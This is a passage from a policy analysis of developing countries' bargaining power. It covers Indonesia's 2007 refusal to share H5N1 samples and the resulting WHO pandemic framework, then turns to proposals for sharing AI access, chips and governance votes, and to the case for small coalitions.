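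Her critics had a strong public health argument. Indonesia had the most human cases, and its strain was more virulent than others. Without its samples, WHO could not properly track how the virus was changing or help manufacturers keep vaccines up to date. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* called the refusal "distressing and potentially dangerous for global public health". The virus never began to spread easily among people, so the gap in monitoring did no known harm, but Indonesia could not have predicted that.

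The legal position was less clear. Indonesia claimed sovereignty over its strains, drawing on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that gives states control over their genetic resources. In *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, Fidler (2008), a law professor, found it plausible that nothing had obliged Indonesia to share, since no treaty governed the network and the health regulations then in force did not cover flu. But he thought the biodiversity treaty a poor fit, because it protects resources that countries have looked after, whereas the virus had invaded Indonesia and everyone wanted to get rid of it.

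The American government argued that revised health regulations, which took effect in June 2007, required countries to share virus samples. The regulations oblige states to give WHO "public health information" but never expressly mention samples.

Supari's motives were probably mixed. Some Indonesian officials told a researcher in 2008 that she was distracting attention from other failures, and others noted that standing up to the West was popular. She also accused the United States of taking samples to develop biological weapons, a charge that Elbe calls outlandish. None of this weakens the complaint about vaccines, which many other governments shared. Health ministers from 18 Asia-Pacific countries called for better access to vaccines in a March 2007 declaration, according to Malaysiakini's *Furthering the common good*. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of developing countries, backed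 Indonesia in May 2008.

### Four years of talks

WHO's members responded on 23 May 2007, when their yearly assembly asked the organisation to create an international vaccine stockpile and draft new terms for sharing samples. In September, Indonesia released samples from two fatal cases in Bali but did not give up its claim.

The talks that followed were slow. In mid-2008 negotiators limited the agreement to flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, which excluded seasonal flu, the vaccine makers' regular business. Supari told her staff that she preferred deadlock to compromise, and the talks broke up without agreement in May 2009. By then a different flu virus, H1N1, was causing a pandemic. WHO distributed vaccines and drugs to developing countries, but there was not enough for everyone, as the virologist Malik Peiris recalls in *One world, one health*.

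Indonesia replaced Supari later that year. Talks resumed, and negotiators reached agreement in April 2011. WHO's assembly unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework the next month.

### How the 2011 framework works

The framework keeps the old network and adds contracts and payments.

1. A national laboratory that finds a flu virus with pandemic potential sends it to the network under a standard contract. The network's laboratories agree not to seek patents on the material.
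2. A company that wants the virus signs a second contract with WHO. A vaccine or antiviral maker has to choose at least two of six commitments. For example, it can donate about 10% of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic, reserve about 10% for WHO at affordable prices, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.
3. Vaccine, drug and test manufacturers that use the network also pay WHO every year. The total is set at half of what the network cost to run in 2010, or about $28 million. WHO spends the money on preparing countries for a pandemic and keeps part of it for emergencies.
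4. In a pandemic, WHO receives its share of the vaccine as it comes off the production line and distributes it according to need.

According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, WHO had collected $350 million by the framework's fifteenth year, or about twelve and a half years of full payments, and used the money to support 86 countries. Egypt's drug regulator and Bolivia's public laboratories credit this support with improving their work. WHO had also signed more than 100 contracts with users outside the network. Together these contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

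A 2009 consultants' estimate that Elbe cites gives an idea of what 11% would mean. They expected manufacturers to make 2.5 billion doses in the first year of an H5N1 pandemic:

2.5 billion × 11% ≈ 275 million doses

That would give one dose to fewer than a fifth of Africa's 1.5 billion people. Capacity may have grown since then, but most people in developing countries would still have to wait.

These promises are untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. A contract with a vaccine company also does not bind the government of the country where the company's factory is located. In 2021 India halted most exports of COVID-19 vaccine, including doses meant for COVAX, the international scheme for supplying poorer countries.

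The framework covers only one type of virus, so it gave WHO no claim to any COVID-19 vaccine. It also left most factories in rich countries. *The 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* concludes that the agreement smoothed over a diplomatic standoff without genuine reform. This seems too harsh, since a yearly payment and a legal claim to a share of output are new, though the agreement did not settle who owns a virus.

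### COVID-19 and the unfinished annex

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. Companies could design vaccines from it without asking any government for a sample. Rich countries bought most of the early doses, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

WHO's assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It aims to have participating manufacturers make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO as they produce them, at least half of that as donations. Countries must finish an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, which will set out the working details, before they can sign the agreement. The United States stayed out of the final talks after President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO.

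WHO member states missed their first deadline for agreeing on pathogen access and benefit sharing, in May 2026, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. A July session also ended without consensus. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want scientists and companies to be able to use genetic sequences anonymously. Developing countries object that nobody could trace which company had used a sequence and owed vaccines in return. The argument for open access is that it speeds up research, as in 2020, when researchers everywhere could start work immediately.

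Negotiators meeting in September were still discussing which pathogens to cover and whether to leave out flu, according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network. Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks in November, Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. On 13 November, members said they now aimed to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

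### Why the refusal led to reform

Indonesia withheld its viruses but stayed in WHO and kept negotiating. In Hirschman's terms, it used a partial exit to strengthen its voice. It had little reason to set up a rival network, because monitoring flu works best when every country takes part. WHO had an equally strong reason to keep Indonesia in, since no other country could supply the strain that was killing Indonesians. Fidler concluded that the 2007 resolution had established that withholding samples was useful, because those who need them "have to come to terms with the need to bargain".

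Elbe argues that the samples were valuable because Western governments feared H5N1. That fear began to fade in 2008, and Indonesia's leverage faded with it. Rich countries were under less pressure by the time negotiators reached a deal in 2011, which may explain why its terms were narrow.

A country also loses its leverage when others can get samples elsewhere. In 2016 Brazilian law delayed foreign researchers' access to samples of the Zika virus. The virus then reached Puerto Rico, where American government scientists could collect it themselves, as *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* recounts.

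### Brazil's minerals

Brazil has the world's second-largest reserves of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and electronic devices. On a visit to Manila on 14 November 2026, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva proposed linking Brazil's minerals to the Philippine chip industry (Silva 2026, *Brazil Offers Minerals for Philippine Chips*).

The two governments signed memoranda only on farming and competition law, according to Exame's *Lula propõe integrar minerais críticos do Brasil à indústria de chips* (2026). The phrase did not refer to a bargain with Washington over AI chips, although it sounds like one. The Philippines makes ordinary chips and components, not Nvidia's processors. The American rule requiring licences for AI chips sent to Brazil came out two days later, but no evidence connects the two events.

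Brazil has been refusing to trade its minerals on American terms. *Governo reage bem à promessa dos EUA de investir em processamento* (2026) reports that in February 2026 it declined to join an American minerals alliance because it wanted to deal with several countries and process the ore at home. In September Lula rejected a proposal for priority American access as "unacceptable" and signed a law to promote domestic processing, according to Xinhua's *Brazil's Lula rejects U.S. critical minerals proposal* (2026). He came closest to linking minerals with AI in October 2025, when his energy minister planned to discuss investment in both data centres and minerals at a meeting with his American counterpart, as GZH's *Em tese, EUA pode ser um bom parceiro para o Brasil* (2025) reports.

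Brazil's position is weaker than its reserves suggest. Manufacturers need refined metal, and China refines almost 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Exame's *Lula diz a Trump que Brasil está aberto a investimentos dos EUA* (2026). Only one rare-earth producer, Serra Verde, is operating in Brazil. A $565 million loan from an American development agency gives Washington influence over where the company's metals go, as Antena 3's *SUA își asigură aprovizionarea cu pământuri rare* reports. The United States therefore secured some of Brazil's rare earths through a company, without having to offer the Brazilian government any chips.

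China's control of rare earth refining gives it bargaining power. In October 2025 it announced new export controls on rare earths. Within weeks, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, and China postponed its own controls in return. Indonesia has some comparable power over nickel. Its ban on exporting nickel ore, in force since 2020, led foreign companies, mostly Chinese, to build smelters there. But nickel is used mainly in steel and batteries, so a shortage would not stop anyone from making AI chips.

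### What else developing countries could withhold

Sites with cheap land and electricity are easier to replace than a virus strain. A company planning a data centre can choose between Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, and if one government asks for too much, the company can go to another. Once the data centre is built, the host government can demand more because the owner cannot move it. However, the chips become outdated within a few years, and a local operator then needs American permission to import new ones.

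Data has much the same weakness as a published genetic sequence, since nobody can take it back once someone has copied it. Developers have already collected most of the public text on the internet. Hospital records or recordings of spoken Hausa would be harder to replace, but developers need them mainly to make products to sell to the countries that supply them.

India waited months for Mythos despite its large market. Smaller countries would have to buy together and agree on which offers to refuse. The cybercrime convention showed the limits of votes at the UN, but they may be more useful in technical standards bodies, where both powers want support for their own companies' methods.

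The closest equivalent to Indonesia's samples may be help in enforcing export controls. The US government wants to know where American chips end up, and only Malaysian or Singaporean officials can inspect warehouses or open customs records in their own countries. As with the virus, American fears make this help more valuable. But while WHO could not punish Indonesia for keeping its samples, a government that stopped helping American investigators could lose access to chips and face restrictions on its exports to the United States.

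## Proposals to share access and votes, and the case for small groups

Indonesia could bargain because rich countries needed its virus samples. Most developing countries have nothing that AI companies need as badly, so several researchers have proposed standing deals that would give these countries access to AI, or a vote on its rules, in return for safety commitments. No government has adopted any of these deals. The table lists five kinds.

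| Proposal | What a state gives | What it gets | Who pays | What limits the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Safety rules for frontier AI, controls on exports to non-members | Chips, subsidised models, training or cash | The members that gain most from AI | Tests before release, secured model weights, expulsion |
| Certification of countries | Licensing of large models and data centres, trade limits on uncertified countries | Open trade in AI, inspections done on its behalf | Each state for its own regulator, or a shared inspectorate | National regulators keep developers' secrets |
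| A jointly built model | Stricter regulation or limits on military AI | Use of the model | Member states and development programmes | Access online or through a licensed body |
| Public computing centres | Projects in the public interest | Computing time | Development banks and donors | Independent review of users |
| Early access for cyber agencies | Vetted staff, secrecy, reports of flaws | Early warning and supervised tests | Developers or their governments | Small teams, no copy of the model |

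### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed that the United States and its democratic allies lead an international agreement on AI. The name and the model come from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States and its allies could lead the agreement because they account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they committed to regulating frontier AI, sharing its benefits and keeping dangerous systems from non-members.

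The commitments depend on each other. Safety rules would burden participating countries, and shared benefits would compensate them. Export controls on chips, cloud computing and dangerous models would stop a country outside the agreement from using looser rules to attract developers. The safety rules would cover only systems that could contribute to a catastrophe, so a Kenyan company's crop-disease app would stay under Kenyan law alone.

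O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, wants the countries receiving the benefits to lead in deciding what those benefits should be. He concedes that many in the Global South feel the International Atomic Energy Agency's programmes fell short, as the record of Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests. China may also offer technology with fewer conditions.

O'Keefe's main worry is that a country could collect chips and model weights, leave the agreement and keep them. Cash and online access to models mostly avoid this problem because the supplier can stop providing them, but that also makes them less attractive to a government that fears being cut off. Since the American order of June 2026, a promise of access has needed a guarantee against the supplier breaking it, as well as the recipient. O'Keefe suggests procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members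 over exports, but he doesn't say how they would work. He also doesn't say how the proposal would be funded.

### Money, access or computing power

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a GovAI report by Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), compares three things that rich countries and companies could share.

Sharing money is the most flexible option, since a government could spend it on electricity or teachers if it needs those more than AI. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would promise in advance to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold. Under another, a public fund would buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends out internationally. Neither has much political support. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, with the excess going to a non-profit, but by the time of the report it was planning to drop the cap. Only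 five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023.

Cheaper access to models would reach individuals faster. A ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $240 a year in January 2025, at least a fifth of average annual income in a low-income country. Dennis and colleagues priced moderate use of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet through its developer interface at about $18 a month, which was 17% of monthly output per person in Ethiopia. At that price, the $3 billion proposed for the UN's Global Fund on AI would pay for:

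$18 × 12 months = $216 a person a year

$3 billion ÷ $216 ≈ 14 million people for one year

That is about one in nine Ethiopians. Prices per token have been falling quickly, so the same money would probably pay for access for many more people now, provided they were online.

Computing power gives a country the most freedom, which also makes it the riskiest thing to share. Dennis and colleagues suggest lending it through cloud services, where the provider can check what kind of work a customer is running, and possibly building controls into future chips. They also warn that chips are of little use without engineers and data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds that policymakers might reasonably prefer chips to stay in countries with strong governments, which are better able to prevent misuse and diversion. This makes sense for security, but it would direct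 chips away from the countries that have the fewest.

Sharing can also make competition more dangerous. If a leading country gives a rival enough technology to narrow the gap, the rival may decide the race is worth entering and cut corners on safety. This risk is greater with a country like India or Brazil than with Malawi, which would stay far from the frontier with almost any plausible amount of help.

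Dennis and colleagues raise another danger, which would probably concern poorer governments most. A powerful state could restrict a technology that companies would otherwise have sold freely, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Benefit sharing could then require countries to bargain for access they already had.

They also raise the opposite objection, that benefit sharing is unnecessary because companies already spread AI through free chatbots and open-weight models. The free Chinese models of 2026 strengthen this objection, except for countries that need the strongest cybersecurity tools.

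### Shared models and computing centres

A state could also own a share of a model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would build or buy advanced systems and distribute them. It would pool money from member states and development programmes, work with the leading companies and help local businesses adapt the models. Governments could offer membership as a reward for accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI.

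*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a more exclusive plan, in which a partnership of American allies would jointly buy a cluster and train a frontier model on it. People in member states could use the model online, or each state could license a national body to run its own copy. A national copy would protect a member against an order like the one in June, but every copy could also be stolen. A footnote discusses a deal with the Global South, on the reasoning that misuse of AI there could threaten rich countries just as a laboratory leak could.

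A less ambitious option is to provide computing centres for universities and public bodies. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposes that development banks and donors help pay for them, with published rules on who qualifies. "Digital public goods" here are AI systems that anyone can use and adapt. Training one large language model can cost $300 million to $400 million, so most of these centres would adapt existing models. The proposal's safeguards include software that users can move to another provider, which would reduce the harm if one donor withdrew.

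### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Two of the 12 contributors worked for Microsoft. The system would work in four steps:

1. The organisation sets minimum safety standards with national regulators.
2. Each country licenses developers that use more than a set amount of computing power, as well as data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
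3. The organisation checks whether the country's laws meet the standards and whether its officials enforce them.
4. Certified countries refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones, and may also refuse to sell them chips.

The model for this is civil aviation, where a country can bar foreign airlines from landing if their home regulator is inadequate. A poor country would not need a large regulator of its own, since the organisation could inspect the country's companies. After a 2016 aviation audit of Kyrgyzstan raised a serious safety concern, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and the country resolved the concern.

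To strengthen enforcement, Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries that adopt the trade restrictions. Punishing a violator usually takes a collective effort that each government hopes others will make, but under this rule governments would have to act collectively to avoid punishing. The weakness is that if one very large market left the scheme, others might follow.

Votes are harder to share than access. The proposed board would include states with and without frontier AI, along with technical experts and civil society groups. The proposal acknowledges that powerful states may need extra influence, such as permanent seats or votes weighted by economic size, or they won't join. The nuclear agency reserves seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and a similar AI board could admit new states as their AI industries grew. Governments would inspect their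 own leading developers, to keep other states from learning technical secrets. Rwanda, for example, could vote on the standards but would have to rely on the US government to confirm that American companies met them.

The import rule could also hurt companies that use Chinese models, even in countries that met every standard. If China stayed out, a Ugandan company that built its product on Alibaba's Qwen might lose its customers in certified countries, although the model had been legal and free when the company chose it.

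### Early warning and testing for cyber agencies

The closest precedent for early warning is a US executive order of 2 June 2026, described in The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*. Under the order, the government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to models with dangerous cyber abilities before release. Participation is voluntary. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws, and aims to get defensive AI to rural hospitals and small banks.

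Few other governments have had comparable access. When Anthropic widened access to Mythos in June, it added Australia's government and, reportedly, NATO, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. All of this access depended on a company's decision, which the US government overrode within weeks for the newer models. A reliable guarantee of access would therefore need the US government's agreement as well as the developer's.

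OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to give defenders advanced AI while they have a temporary advantage over attackers. Giving the same access to Ghana's or Bangladesh's cyber agency would carry the usual risk of leaks, and some governments might use the tools against journalists or opponents.

However, an agency can learn of a serious flaw in a payment system its banks use, and get the fix, without access to the model that found it. Opening the American clearinghouse to vetted foreign agencies would be a cheap way to do this. Small countries could also apply for testing access together, through a regional team. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together, which applies even more to small countries.

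### The case for small groups

Defenders of small groups reply that most of these proposals would take years, and that poor countries would suffer along with everyone else if AI caused a disaster in the meantime. Trager and colleagues hoped that governments would agree on the structure of their proposed organisation within six months of a summit, but three years after Bletchley the organisation does not exist.

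Few states can build frontier AI, so few need to agree on how to govern it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team is part of an American institute that fears smarter-than-human AI could escape human control. It argues that a halt to developing such AI could work without worldwide adoption, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could detect and deter projects elsewhere. The institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would start with the United States and China. It would let people keep using today's safe AI applications, so countries left out of the talks would not lose the tools they already had.

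Compliance is also easier to check in a small group, because inspectors could cover most of the world's largest clusters by visiting only the United States and China.

Large groups that decide by consensus give every member a veto. One objection was enough to block each of the last two Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review texts that came up for decision. Such groups can also reward delay, because whoever holds out longest can ask for the most. India, for example, got its nuclear waiver after decades outside the treaty. AI developers also gain another few months of unregulated work with each failed session.

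Finally, a small group does not have to win agreement by sharing the technology it is trying to control. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that wider access can itself be dangerous.

These arguments are strong for the first few years of an agreement but weaker for the years after. Adan made this point in 2023, when she argued that capabilities would spread to states that had no part in the rules. A coalition could control every chip factory in the world and still need Malaysian customs officers to stop a shipment leaving the port. A company that wanted to avoid the coalition's rules could look for a host country with cheap power and no licensing law. It could also recruit widely, since skilled researchers move easily. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India had stayed there.

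The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer suggests that the two approaches can work in sequence. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it initially. It restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. China and India still refused to join until the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay poorer countries' costs. Both joined within two years of that agreement. Every UN member had ratified the protocol by 2009.

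The ozone case was somewhat favorable to this method because a few companies made most of the chemicals and had substitutes to sell, whereas a country that gives up a powerful AI model may have nothing to replace it. But it does show that a small group can grow if outsiders can join on published terms and somebody pays. Trager and colleagues also recommend starting with a small group if necessary, partly because the threat of going ahead without the others can speed up wider talks.

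### Whether fair treatment changes behaviour

Adan claims that governments stay committed when they feel valued early, but most of the relevant experiments study individuals.

Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg (2019) ran a survey experiment in four countries in different parts of the world, varying what people read about how international organisations make decisions and what they achieve. Both fair procedures and good results raised confidence in the organisations. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) asked about 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to judge climate agreements with randomly varied terms. Support was higher when more countries took part and when the costs were shared fairly, but it fell as the costs rose. The respondents in this second study all lived in rich countries, so none was judging an agreement from the position of somebody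 left out.

Some experiments also measured what people did. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) had students play a game in which each did better by cheating unless the group adopted a fine. The players voted on the fine, and a computer randomly either followed the vote or imposed its own choice. The fine raised cooperation more when the players had chosen it. Benjamin Olken (2010) randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to pick development projects either in meetings of representatives or by direct vote. Villagers who voted were much more satisfied and said they were more willing to contribute, though the projects chosen differed far less.

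People will also give up money to punish an unfair offer, at least when the sum is small. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Players typically refuse offers of less than a fifth of the money about half the time. When Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) raised the sum from 20 to 20,000 rupees in poor villages in north-east India, refusals almost disappeared. A finance ministry deciding whether to accept a billion dollars' worth of chips on humiliating terms is much closer to the high-stakes game.

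Studies of states give the theory less support. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2019) counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organisations since 1945. They linked withdrawals mainly to diverging interests and to the departure of other members, especially a leading one. Thomas Sommerer and colleagues (2022) used press coverage to identify legitimacy crises in 32 organisations between 1985 and 2020. Some crises weakened the organisations, but others led to reforms that strengthened them.

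Pressure through markets has a clearer record. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) analysed 82 of the better studies of treaties' effects and found that most treaties had failed to achieve their aims, except those on trade and finance. In other fields, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to help. Trager and colleagues cite this study in support of conditional trade, although a trade treaty differs from a safety treaty backed by import bans. A closer precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, a body of about 40 members that sets anti-money-laundering rules for nearly every country. IMF researchers estimated in 2021 that being put on its "grey list" cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. This gives listed governments a strong reason to comply with rules that most of them did not write.

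These findings are weak evidence of how states will behave over decades. The views people express in surveys would have to affect how they vote, their votes would have to change government policy, and later governments would have to keep that policy. Few elections in developing countries will be decided by who tests frontier models. Officials also see international organisations differently from the public, usually more favourably. Experiments last an hour or a season, while India worked on its rocket engine for twenty years. The data on withdrawals also leave out less visible forms of defection, such as refusing to inspect a warehouse or share a customs record.
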